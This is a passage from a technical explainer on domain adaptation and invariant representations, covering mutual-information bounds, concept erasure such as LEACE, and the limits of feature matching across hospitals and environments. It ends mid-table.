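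*Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that papers on medical images often claim invariance to scanners or hospitals without measuring how much of that information remains. Where researchers do measure it, the gap that Elazar and Goldberg found still appears. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions became less correlated with the true attributes during training, yet a classifier trained afterwards could still recover those attributes. A stronger adversarial weight usually made the later classifier worse at recovering them.

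### Matching distributions without a classifier

A penalty on the distance between two feature distributions can replace the domain classifier. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares them through a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two feature vectors are:

MMD² = E[k(a,a′)] + E[k(b,b′)] − 2E[k(a,b)]

Here a and a′ are features of two independent images from hospital A, and b and b′ are features of two independent images from hospital B. The result is zero if features from different hospitals are as similar as features from the same hospital.

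The kernel determines what an MMD of zero guarantees. With k(a,b) = ab, MMD² is the squared difference between the two averages, so it is zero for the five-value example above. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(a−b)²/2) gives 0.15 for the same example. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so in principle it can detect any difference. In practice, detection also depends on the kernel's width. Making the kernel ten times wider reduces the value in the example to less than one ten-millionth, which is too small to distinguish from zero with any batch of images.

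*CORAL* (correlation alignment), a method by Baochen Sun and colleagues, penalises the difference between the two environments' covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. In the five-value example, the variance of Z is 1 at both hospitals, so the penalty is zero. This kind of penalty takes little compute and is stable because there is no competing classifier to train, but it guarantees only that the covariances match.

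### An upper bound from reconstruction

The domain classifier provides a lower bound on I(Z;D), and pushing a lower bound down guarantees nothing. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, derived an upper bound to minimise instead. Z is computed from the image X alone, so it can contain information about D only through X. This gives

I(Z;D) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|D)

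The last term equals H(X|D) − H(X|Z,D). To estimate H(X|Z,D), they train a decoder that reconstructs the image from the features and the domain label together. Its cross-entropy, CE(decoder), can't be lower than H(X|Z,D), so

I(Z;D) ≤ I(Z;X) − H(X|D) + CE(decoder)

Minimising the right-hand side compresses the features while keeping the image recoverable. The decoder also receives the domain label, so the feature extractor can compress Z further by leaving the domain out. If the decoder is poor, the bound is too high, but it still does not underestimate the domain information in Z.

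The bound includes an unknown constant, H(X|D), which is the variety of images within each environment. Training can ignore this constant, but without its value we can't use the bound to determine how many bits of domain information remain. Moyer and colleagues also had to approximate I(Z;X) from the distances between the feature distributions of different inputs in a batch.

The method was tested on 45,222 US census records. The task was to predict something about each person's finances, and gender was the attribute to remove. New classifiers were then trained to recover gender from the frozen features.

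| Method | Accuracy in recovering gender | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the more common label | 0.675 | 0.752 |
| Autoencoder with an MMD penalty | 0.882 | 0.842 |
| Adversarial training | 0.888 | 0.831 |
| Upper bound | 0.776 | 0.842 |

The upper bound left much less information about gender without reducing task accuracy, though 0.776 is still well above guessing. The adversary trained alongside the features had predicted gender poorly, but a new one predicted it easily. The choice of test mattered for the MMD method too. Its original paper had used logistic regression to look for leakage. Moyer and colleagues reproduced that paper's figure with the same test, but stronger classifiers recovered far more. On a second dataset of only 1,000 credit records, the methods performed about equally.

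### Why the features need noise

Moyer and colleagues' feature extractor adds random noise to its output. An ordinary feature extractor is deterministic, so the same image always gives the same numbers. When images and features vary continuously, this typically makes I(Z;X) infinite, because an exact real number has infinitely many digits. The upper bound is then useless.

I(Z;D) stays finite, but it can jump when the features change only slightly. Suppose Z is 0 for every image from hospital A and ε for every image from hospital B. For any nonzero ε, Z identifies the hospital, so I(Z;D) is 1 bit. It stays at 1 bit as ε shrinks from 1 to 0.001 and drops to 0 only when ε reaches zero. The exact mutual information would therefore give the feature extractor no gradient for reducing ε. Domain-adversarial training works without noise only because a domain classifier with moderate weights separates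 the hospitals less well when ε is small.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ removes the jump. When ε is small compared with σ,

I(Z;D) ≈ 0.18 (ε/σ)² bits

With σ = 0.01, a gap of 0.001 carries about 0.002 bits, and a gap of 0.1 carries almost the full bit. Narrowing the gap now steadily lowers the information. The noise must stay in place when the classifier is in use, or the lost information returns. Training also needs a penalty or limit on feature size, since multiplying the features by 1,000 would make the same noise negligible. In Moyer and colleagues' method, the penalty on I(Z;X) serves this purpose.

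### CLUB

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, proposed another upper bound, which requires no decoder. Applied to features and domain labels, it is

I(Z;D) ≤ E_true[log₂ p(D|Z)] − E_shuffled[log₂ p(D|Z)]

The averages are over true and shuffled pairs, as in MINE. For the lung sign in the two-hospital example, the averages are −0.93 and −1.07, so the bound is 0.13 bits, about twice the true value of 0.07. When Z identifies the hospital with certainty, some shuffled pairs have zero probability, so the bound is infinite, although the true value is 1 bit.

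The guarantee requires the true probabilities p(D|Z), which nobody knows for a neural network's features. Cheng and colleagues replace them with a network's estimate q(D|Z), and acknowledge that the result may not be an upper bound. If the network outputs one half for everything, both averages are −1 and the estimated information is zero, whatever the features contain. The learned version of CLUB can therefore fail in the same way as a domain classifier. Cheng and colleagues prove that if q is close to the true distribution, the estimate is either a valid upper bound or wrong by only a small amount, but checking whether q is close runs into the original problem that the true distribution is unknown.

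The CLUB experiment on domain adaptation used two feature extractors, one for content and one for the domain, and minimised the mutual information between their outputs rather than limiting I(Z;D) directly. When transferring from MNIST to MNIST-M, the version of CLUB that samples one shuffled pair per image reached 94.6% accuracy. The same system reached 88.4% with MINE, which is based on a lower bound, and 76.4% and 76.2% with two other upper bounds. Using an upper bound therefore does not by itself explain CLUB's advantage. The experiment measured accuracy on the target domain, so it does not show how much domain information the content features retained.

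### What a sample can prove

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on every method that estimates mutual information from samples. Take any procedure that gives a lower bound and is correct with at least 99% probability for every possible distribution. From N samples, with at least 96% probability, its answer will be no higher than

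2 ln N + 5 nats

For 2,000 images, this limit is about 20 nats, or 29 bits. The limit exists because rare events can contribute much of the information, and a sample is unlikely to contain them. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof by Belghazi and colleagues that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. The corrected proof shows that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the range of the statistics network's scores.

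This limit matters for the information between two long feature vectors, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, or between features and images. It hardly matters for I(Z;D), which is at most 1 bit for two balanced environments.

Proving that I(Z;D) is low is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose the feature space is divided into a billion equally likely cells, each assigned at random to one of the two hospitals, so that the cell determines the hospital. In a sample of 2,000 images, the chance that any two share a cell is about 0.2%. If none do, the hospital labels look like coin tosses, and no test on those images could distinguish this case from one where the features are independent of the hospital. A label predictor trained on the same images couldn't use the pattern either. A useful test therefore measures what domain information realistic classifiers can recover, and those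 classifiers should be at least as powerful as the label predictor.

### Exact erasure for linear classifiers

An exact guarantee is possible for linear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can predict the environment with a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the average feature vector is the same in every environment. This holds for every convex loss, including cross-entropy. With such a loss, a linear classifier's average loss in each environment is at least its loss on that environment's average feature vector. If those average vectors are all equal, the classifier can do no better than a constant guess.

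Their method, *least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the features as little as possible. It computes the edited features with one formula and needs no adversarial training:

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − E[Z])

From right to left, the formula subtracts the overall average from z and applies W, which rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P then keeps only the directions that correlate with the domain label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from z removes the linear information about the domain. With two environments, this removes one direction.

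Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from the features that BERT, a language model, computes for short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than by guessing, while accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the profession classifier was right fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining that classifier on the edited features raised it to 0.158. The gap compares women and men in the same profession, whereas LEACE only guarantees that their average features are equal across all professions combined.

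The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. In the five-value example, the averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing and Z still identifies every image. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found the same weakness in pretrained image networks. They applied LEACE to features from four networks, using 85 pairs of celebrity-face attributes, and then tried to recover the erased attribute.

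| Classifier | Average AUC after LEACE, range over four networks |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, on new images | 0.538–0.554 |
| Nonlinear, on new images | 0.863–0.903 |

The score of 0.5 follows mathematically from the method, so it isn't evidence that the attribute is gone. On new images, the averages differ slightly because LEACE estimates them from a limited sample, and a nonlinear network recovers most of the attribute.

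He and colleagues also tested chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to erase was a chest drain. The diagnosis alone predicts the drain with an AUC of 0.886. After LEACE, new classifiers reached 0.804, which suggested that the features revealed less about the drain than the diagnosis does. But among patients with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis cannot help predict the drain, they reached 0.771, showing leakage that was not apparent from the overall score. Another correction, which subtracts the drain's average effect from each feature, made the drain easier for a nonlinear classifier to detect within each diagnosis than in the original features.

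### Nonlinear erasure

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, unless we know in detail how the data arose, no practical edit to the features can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering an attribute without also destroying useful information. In the worst case, features could hide an attribute the way encryption hides a message. They also report that erasure designed for one kernel tends not to work against another.

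Later methods are designed to protect against broader sets of classifiers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents LEOPARD, which matches the feature distributions of different groups and keeps only a chosen number of dimensions. The fewer it keeps, the harder the attribute is to recover. In tests on word vectors, gender became almost impossible to predict. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) measures how much useful information the features lose as erasure proceeds, and reports better results than earlier methods on several language models.

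When a new classifier scores low, the attribute may be gone or may only be harder to recover. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) makes this point about earlier nonlinear methods. Its own method trains an autoencoder to keep as much information about the input as possible while making the features independent of the attribute. The paper proves that this removes the attribute completely if certain conditions hold for the whole population, but a finite dataset can only approximate those conditions.

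## Why matched features can still fail in a new environment

Even if training removes all information about the environment from the features, the label predictor can misclassify every image from the target environment. The usual justification for domain-adversarial training is a theorem that bounds the target error by a sum of terms. Training lowers two of these terms, but a third depends on the learned features and can rise unnoticed.

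### Measuring the distance between environments

The theorem compares environments by the *H-divergence*, which Park and Lee also used. For source and target, and a set H of yes-or-no classifiers such as all networks of a given design, it is

d_H = 2 × max over h in H of |P_source(h = 1) − P_target(h = 1)|

where P_source(h = 1) is the share of source images for which h answers "yes". It is 0 if every classifier in H answers "yes" equally often in both environments, and 2 if some classifier answers "yes" to every source image and to no target image.

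The error rate of a domain classifier provides an estimate. Let "yes" mean "source", and let ε be the classifier's error rate on equal numbers of source and target images. It errs on the source images it rejects and the target images it accepts, so

2ε = [1 − P_source(h = 1)] + P_target(h = 1)

Rearranging gives P_source(h = 1) − P_target(h = 1) = 1 − 2ε, and the estimated divergence is 2(1 − 2ε). Ganin and colleagues used this estimate, called the *proxy A-distance*, to compare features before and after adversarial training.

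| Domain classifier's error ε | Estimated divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 0 |
| 0.35 (lung sign only) | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 2 |

The divergence depends on the set of classifiers H as well as on the data. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, point out that if H contains only classifiers that give every input the same answer, the divergence is zero for any two environments. If H contains every possible classifier, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

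### A limit on the target error

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the theorem in 2006 and later refined it. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give the refined form. For every label predictor h in H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d_HΔH + β

Of the three terms, ordinary training reduces only the source error. The middle term is again a divergence, but for a different set of classifiers, HΔH. Each classifier in this set outputs "yes" exactly where two label predictors from H disagree. The last term, β, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve, and h* is the classifier that achieves it.

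1. Wherever h is wrong in the target, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target.
2. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source by at most ½ d_HΔH.
3. Wherever h and h* disagree in the source, one of them is wrong, so they disagree there no more often than the sum of their source errors.

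Adding the three inequalities gives the theorem. The second step also determines how powerful the domain classifier must be. Ganin and colleagues require only that it can represent every label predictor, but here it must also be able to represent the disagreement between any two of them. Ganin and Lempitsky, who start from the refined theorem, have this requirement and suggest building the classifier from two copies of the label predictor, followed by a small network that learns to detect when the copies differ.

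These quantities describe whole populations, so a version for finite data needs further terms for sampling error. With n images from each environment, the version that Ganin and colleagues restate adds

√[(4/n)(V ln(2en/V) + ln(4/δ))] + 4√[(1/n)(V ln(2n/V) + ln(4/δ))]

Here V is the *VC dimension* of H, a measure of its flexibility, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. A linear classifier on nine features has V = 10. At δ = 0.05, the two terms add up to 1.48 for 1,000 images per environment and to 0.20 for 100,000. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for the smaller sample. Neural networks usually have a far larger V, which makes the two terms larger for the same number of images.

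The bound can be loose even with unlimited data. A classifier that follows the lung sign is wrong for 25% of patients at either hospital. The source error is 0.25, half the divergence is 0.3, and β is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the upper bound on the target error is 1.05, while the actual target error is 0.25. The theorem is therefore useful mainly as a guide to what training should reduce.

### The term that depends on the features

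The theorem applies to fixed features, but domain-adversarial training changes them. In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) show that applying the bound to a learned Z limits the classifiers to those that work from Z, which are a subset of those that could work from the original image. This restriction cannot increase the divergence or decrease β.

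Training therefore lowers the source error and the divergence, and nothing in its objective limits β. Measuring β would require target labels.

Some failures are easy to notice. For example, if the feature extractor outputs the same numbers for every image, the divergence is zero but the source error is high. A failure is harder to notice when the source error also falls to zero.

### A counterexample on a line

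Zhao and colleagues construct such a case with a single number x as the input.

| | Range of x (uniform) | Label is 1 when |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −1 to 0 | x > −½ |
| Target | 1 to 2 | x < 3/2 |

One classifier handles both environments perfectly by answering 1 whenever x lies between −½ and 3/2. On the original input, β is therefore zero.

Now the feature extractor adds 1 to every x up to 0 and subtracts 1 from every positive x. This maps both the source interval [−1, 0] and the target interval [1, 2] onto [0, 1]. Z is uniform on [0, 1] in both environments, so I(Z;D) is zero and no domain classifier can do better than guessing. In the source, the label is 1 when z is above ½, so a label predictor that learns this rule makes no source errors. Four sample points show what the same rule predicts in the target.

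| Environment | x | True label | z | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Source | −0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Target | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Target | 1.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

The predictor is wrong for every target point, because subtracting 1 puts the target's class 1 below ½, where the source has class 0. No other predictor on Z is accurate in both environments either, because the correct answers for any z are opposite in the two. Each prediction is right in one environment and wrong in the other, so source error and target error always sum to 1, and reducing source error raises target error by the same amount.

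The theorem still holds, but the feature extractor has raised β from 0 to 1. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the target error is at most 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which is true of any error rate.

A different feature extractor, z = |x − ½|, would have worked. Its output is uniform on [½, 3/2] in both environments, and in both the label is 1 exactly when z is below 1. It also achieves zero source error and zero divergence, so the training objective gives it the same score as the extractor that fails. Choosing between them requires target labels or an assumption from outside the data.

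### A bound with a conditional-shift term

The counterexample also shows a gap in Ganin and Lempitsky's argument. They assume *covariate shift*, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but a given input has the same label probabilities in both environments. From this they conclude that matching the features makes accuracy equal in both. In the counterexample, a single rule labels every x correctly, so the assumption holds for the input, but it fails for the features because x = −0.8 and x = 1.2 have different labels and the same z. Johansson and colleagues explain that the label probabilities at a given z are an average over all the inputs that map to it, so two environments with different mixes of those inputs can have different averages. Covariate shift is guaranteed to carry over from X to Z only if the feature extractor is *invertible*, meaning that no two inputs share the same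 features.

Zhao and colleagues therefore prove a bound that replaces β with a direct measure of conditional shift. Let f_S and f_T be the probabilities that the label is 1 given the input, in the source and the target. Then

target error ≤ source error + d + min(E_source|f_S − f_T|, E_target|f_S − f_T|)

Here d is a divergence, without the factor of 2, for classifiers that detect where two members of H differ by more than a set amount. E_source and E_target are averages over inputs from the source and target environments. When labels follow a fixed rule in each environment, E_target|f_S − f_T| is the error from applying the source's rule to the target, and E_source|f_S − f_T| is the error from applying the target's rule to the source. As before, a version for finite samples adds terms for the flexibility of H.

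For the features in the counterexample, f_S and f_T are opposite everywhere, so the last term of the bound is 1 and the bound equals the true target error. On the original input, the last term is only ½, because the source's rule, "1 above −½", when extended to the target, predicts 1 for every point and is right for half of them. The feature extractor removed the difference between the distributions but doubled the conditional shift.

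Unlike β, the new term doesn't depend on the choice of H. But computing it requires the target's labels, so the bound explains the failure without making it easier to detect during training. The target error will be small if the source error is small, the features match, and the relation between features and labels is similar in both environments.

### Pairing the wrong classes

The feature extractor in the counterexample adds 1 in one environment and subtracts 1 in the other. Shu and colleagues show that any sufficiently flexible feature extractor can treat two environments differently, provided that no input can occur in both.

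Suppose half the patients at each hospital have the disease, and the hospitals use different scanners. A flexible feature extractor can recognise the scanner internally and output a single number.

| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (source) | 1 | 0 |
| Hospital B (target) | 0 | 1 |

The feature extractor outputs 1 for half the images from each hospital, so the output alone can't be used to tell where an image came from. The label predictor learns that 1 means disease, which is right for every patient at hospital A and wrong for every patient at hospital B. A test for leakage would not detect that the feature extractor used the scanner to produce this output.

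Shu and colleagues use the same construction to question the claim that matching tightens the bound. The set of classifiers whose features match across environments includes one that labels the target correctly and one that reverses every label there. These two classifiers agree on every source image and disagree on every target image, so d_HΔH is at its maximum of 2, as it would be without any matching.

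The proof by Shu and colleagues assumes unlimited flexibility and perfect optimisation. They acknowledge that domain-adversarial training often works, and suggest that the limits of real convolutional networks and gradient-based training prevent such arbitrary pairings. To test the effect of flexibility, they trained DANN with MNIST as the source and SVHN as the target, attaching the domain classifier to different layers. A later layer has more of the network before it to rearrange the features. They used logistic regression to estimate a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the feature distributions. The table omits two layers at which training was unstable.

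| Layers between the domain classifier's input and the output | Divergence, at least | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.644 | 99.0% | 52.5% |
| 6 | 0.486 | 99.2% | 60.3% |
| 5 | 0.235 | 99.3% | 57.9% |
| 4 | 0.012 | 97.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 0.036 | 94.8% | 33.8% |
| 1 | 0.002 | 98.6% | 35.0% |

Moving the domain classifier from six layers before the output to one layer before it barely changed source accuracy and cut the measured divergence almost to zero, but target accuracy fell from 60.3% to 35.0%. An unadapted network reached 40.9% in what appears to be the same set-up, so the best-matched features did worse than no adaptation. The divergence was measured with logistic regression, which can miss nonlinear differences, so the features may have kept some domain information that it did not detect. Either way, low source error and low measured divergence did not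 predict high target accuracy.

Shu and colleagues add a penalty based on the *cluster assumption*, that inputs form clusters and each cluster belongs to one class. The penalty pushes the boundary between predicted classes away from dense groups of target images. It raised the best target accuracy in this test to 73.3%. The assumption rules out features that split a cluster between two classes, but not features that completely swap two clusters, since each cluster would still get a single label.

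### Environments that do not overlap

The swap was possible because no image could have come from both hospitals. Overlap makes the problem much easier. The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it. If the source's support includes the target's and covariate shift holds, we can estimate the target error from the source alone by giving each source example the weight

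w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

Suppose 10% of the patients at the source hospital are children, compared with 60% at the target. *Importance weighting* multiplies each child's error by 6 and each adult's by 0.44, without requiring the features to match. A strict invariance constraint would remove any feature that distinguishes children from adults, even if the disease looks different in children. However, a few heavily weighted examples make the estimate noisy. If the source hospital treats no children, weighting can't help, because there are no labeled examples of children to learn from. The feature extractor can still make children's features resemble those of adults, but there are no labels to check whether sick children are matched with sick adults.

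Johansson and colleagues show that a distance between distributions can fail to reveal whether the source covers the target. They compare one problem where the source covers the whole target but with different frequencies, and another where part of the target lies outside the source. The maximum mean discrepancy is smaller in the second problem, although only the first has enough information to determine the target's labels.

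They propose a measure of missing support instead. It considers the regions where the source density is below a threshold and the target density is at least as high, and subtracts the source's share of examples there from the target's share. With a threshold of 0.2, the measure is 0 for the first problem and 0.33 for the second. It appears in their own bound:

target error ≤ weighted source error + M × (missing support) + η

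M is the largest possible loss on one example. The first term uses importance weights where the source density is high enough and a weight of 1 elsewhere. Estimating the first two terms doesn't require target labels. The last term, η, is the target error minus what it would be if labels depended on Z in the target as they do in the source. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, the first two terms are 0 and η is 1.

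An invertible feature extractor makes η zero but can't increase the overlap between environments. To increase the overlap, an extractor must give different inputs the same features, which can raise η. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that less invertible extractors tend to have a larger η, which would support penalizing features from which a decoder can't reconstruct the image.

Another experiment tested DANN on targets that the source covers completely, using MNIST as the source and MNIST with more and more digit classes removed as the target. DANN's target error rose steadily as classes were removed, although ordinary training on the source should do well on such a target. A new label predictor, trained with target labels on DANN's frozen features, was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on the target. The features still distinguished the target's digits, but the label predictor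 trained on the source no longer mapped them to the correct labels.

A lack of overlap doesn't always cause failure. No colour image from MNIST-M could have come from black-and-white MNIST, yet DANN closes more than half of the accuracy gap between them. Johansson and colleagues take such results as evidence that some feature is both invariant and predictive. Such a feature probably exists here because the digit's shape survives the change of background. The method can't work perfectly without such a feature, but training may fail to find it even when it exists.

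### Matching the background instead of the object

A spurious feature can satisfy the invariance constraint just as well as a useful one can. In the earlier example, both environments have equal numbers of cows and camels. In the source, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, and in the target the backgrounds are swapped.

| Features kept | I(Z;D) | Lowest source error | Target error of that rule |
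|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0 bits | 0% | 0% |
| Background | 0 bits | 0% | 100% |
| Both | 1 bit | 0% | Depends on the rule |

Half the images in each environment show grass, so the background alone doesn't indicate the environment, and neither does the animal alone. Together they always identify it, because a cow on grass can only come from the source. Under a strict constraint, the feature extractor can therefore keep either one but not both, and the training objective doesn't favor the animal. If the background is easier to learn, the constraint can make the extractor drop the animal's shape, which it would otherwise have kept. Johansson and colleagues give an example with the same structure, using two continuous variables.

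A few source images of cows on sand would break the tie, because the background would no longer predict every source label. They would also add overlap between the environments. But when such images are rare, relying on the background adds little source error, and an imprecise estimate of the divergence can outweigh that increase.

The estimate is especially imprecise when there are few target images. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, identify scarce target data and spurious features as two common conditions under which matching becomes unreliable. Suppose the features already match and someone tests a domain classifier on ten new images from each environment. Its error rate will typically differ from one half by about 0.11 by chance, which shifts the estimated divergence by about 0.45 on a scale from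 0 to 2. With 500 images from each, the shift is only about 0.06. A small target sample may also contain more sand than the target as a whole, and training would then adjust the features to remove a difference that doesn't exist.

Kim and colleagues argue that methods such as DANN match overall distributions without preserving the meaning of the features, so they often align the background, a person's gender or a colour instead of the features that determine the class. This is especially likely in their tests with spurious features, because the target contains only a rare combination of class and attribute. For example, if the target consists of water birds on land, the source images with the most similar backgrounds mostly show land birds, so matching by background gives the water birds the features of land birds.

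Matching features based on the bird's shape would not fully solve the problem either. The source contains both kinds of bird, but the target contains no land birds. If the features have the same distribution in both environments, the label predictor must call the same share of birds "land birds" in each, and every such prediction in the target is an error. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower limit on the combined source and target error when the two environments have different class proportions.

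## What invariance costs when labels and environments are correlated

The target without land birds is an extreme case of *label shift*, in which the classes occur in different proportions in different environments. Under label shift, the task label carries information about the environment. Features that determine the label carry at least as much information about the environment, so they can't satisfy the constraint I(Z;D) = 0.

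The two hospitals from the first example show how much this costs. They are equally large, and 80% of patients at hospital A and 20% at hospital B have the disease, so the diagnosis carries 0.278 bits of information about the hospital. Assume for now that the images contain enough evidence for a perfect diagnosis, so that any error comes from the constraint. If a label predictor can compute Y from Z, then

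I(Z;D) ≥ I(Y;D) = 0.278 bits

because processing the features can't add information about the hospital. The goal digit in the toy imitation example conflicts with a strict constraint for the same reason.

### The smallest possible error

If the features are independent of the hospital, so are the predictions, and the classifier calls the same share r of patients diseased at both hospitals. At hospital A the true share is 0.8, and each wrong prediction moves the predicted share by only one patient. The error rate there is at least |0.8 − r|, and at hospital B it is at least |r − 0.2|. By the triangle inequality,

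error at A + error at B ≥ |0.8 − r| + |r − 0.2| ≥ 0.6

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves this for any two groups and any algorithm. The paper is about fairness, so D is an attribute such as gender, and *demographic parity* means that predictions are independent of D.

At least one hospital must have an error rate of 30% or more. The overall error can still be small, because the bound does not depend on how many patients each hospital supplied. If hospital A supplied 90% of the patients, a classifier could be right about all of hospital A's patients and wrong about 60% of hospital B's, for an overall error of 6%.

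Calling every patient diseased also satisfies the constraint, but the errors then sum to 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. Reaching 0.6 takes more elaborate features, such as these with three values:

| Value of Z | Patients at hospital A | Patients at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| "Diseased" | 20%, all diseased | 20%, all diseased |
| "Uncertain" | 60%, all diseased | 60%, all healthy |
| "Healthy" | 20%, all healthy | 20%, all healthy |

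Each value is equally common at both hospitals, so I(Z;D) is zero. The label predictor has to treat all "uncertain" patients alike, and either guess is wrong for 60% of the patients at one hospital. If hospital A is the source, the predictor learns that "uncertain" means diseased. It then makes no errors at hospital A but misclassifies 60% of patients at hospital B. Matching the features has created a conditional shift, since the same value now goes with opposite labels at the two hospitals.

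The feature extractor can produce these values only by recognising the hospital and processing its patients' images accordingly. Features that depend on the image only through the diagnosis do worse. *DisRFM* (2026), a paper on adaptation between sets of graphs, shows this with the same kind of example. It uses the *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. If the total variation between the two hospitals' features is at most δ, then that between the two classes' features is at most δ/(1 − 2η), where η is the share of patients whose diagnosis is untypical of their hospital. Here η is 0.2, so the limit is δ/0.6. At δ = 0 the features carry no information about the disease, and the errors at the two hospitals sum to 1. At δ = 0.1 the average error is at least 42%.

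In practice, training achieves only approximate invariance. Zhao and Gordon show that the lower limit on the summed errors then falls from 0.6 to 0.6 minus the total variation between the hospitals' feature distributions. The lung sign appears in 65% of images from hospital A and 35% from hospital B, so the total variation is 0.3 and the limit is also 0.3. The errors of a classifier that follows the sign sum to 0.5 because the sign is unreliable.

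### A looser bound from the Jensen–Shannon divergence

The lower limit that Zhao and colleagues proved for domain adaptation uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. Let d_JS be the square root of that divergence. Then

source error + target error ≥ ½ [d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features)]²

where each d_JS compares the source with the target. The theorem requires two classes, a fixed labelling rule in each environment, predictions that depend on the input only through Z, and a label distance at least as large as the feature distance. The logarithms are to base 2, so the divergence is at most 1.

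For two equally common environments, the divergence between the label distributions is I(Y;D), which is 0.278 bits, and its square root is 0.527. If the features match exactly, the bound is ½ × 0.527² ≈ 0.14, less than a quarter of the 0.6 from the direct argument.

The proof also uses a triangle inequality. It goes from the source's true labels to the source's predictions, then to the target's predictions, and from there to the target's true labels. The middle distance can't exceed the distance between the features, and each outer distance is at most the square root of an error rate. This gives

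√(source error) + √(target error) ≥ d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features)

When the features are matched and the source error is zero, the target error is at least 0.278. Replacing the sum of square roots with a plain sum of errors can halve this bound, and here it lowers the bound from 0.278 to 0.139.

The bound becomes looser still when the proof replaces the error rate with a divergence. Suppose a classifier calls half the patients diseased at both hospitals. Its error rate at hospital A is at least 0.3, but the divergence between the 80–20 split of labels and the 50–50 split of predictions is only 0.07 bits, so the proof uses only the weaker fact that the error rate is at least 0.07. When the two proportions are close, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of their difference, while the smallest possible error rate is proportional to the difference itself.

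| Positives in the two environments | Direct bound | Jensen–Shannon bound |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0.5 |

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may not be the tightest. In their example on a line, half the inputs in each environment are positive, so the bound is zero even though the errors sum to 1. The direct bound is also zero, because both bounds measure only the error due to label shift. Zhao and colleagues also prove that their bound holds when source and target have separate feature extractors, so it still applies to ADDA, which uses an extra extractor.

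They looked for the effect by training DANN on four transfers between three digit collections with different class proportions. Target accuracy peaked within ten iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory but isn't strong evidence for it, since the late decline on Office-31 was even larger without the domain classifier.

### Task information against domain information

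*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) plots every possible representation as a point on an *information plane*, with task information I(Y;Z) on the horizontal axis and domain information I(Z;D) on the vertical axis. The ideal point is the bottom right corner, with full task information and no domain information. The *feasible region* contains the points that some representation can reach, and its *frontier* contains those where neither quantity can improve without the other getting worse.

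For classification with two classes and two environments, they calculate two points on the frontier, assuming that the input determines both the label and the environment. Under perfect invariance, the most task information available is

H(Y) − Δ × H(D)

where Δ is the difference between the two shares of positives. In the hospital example this is 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 bits. The three-valued features above reach it, since 40% of patients have a certain diagnosis and the other 60% are a coin toss. At the other end, features with full task information must carry at least I(Y;D) = 0.278 bits about the hospital, and features that contain only the diagnosis carry exactly that.

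The loss of task information, unlike the sum of the error rates, depends on the sizes of the environments. If hospital A supplied 90% of the patients, H(D) would be 0.47 bits, and the constraint would remove only 0.28 bits of task information instead of 0.6. As with the overall error of 6%, the loss is smaller because the classifier's errors can fall mostly on the smaller hospital's patients.

The feasible region is convex because a feature extractor can toss a biased coin for each image and use one of two representations depending on the result. Varying the bias reaches every point on the straight line between the points those two representations achieve. The line between the two calculated points is therefore feasible, but the true frontier may lie beyond it, so Zhao, Dan and colleagues have only an *inner bound* for classification. The example shows that the gap between this bound and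 the frontier can be substantial. Suppose the features put only 30% of patients at each hospital in the "uncertain" group, again all diseased at A and all healthy at B, and identify the diagnosis of everyone else.

| Features | Task information (bits) | Domain information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
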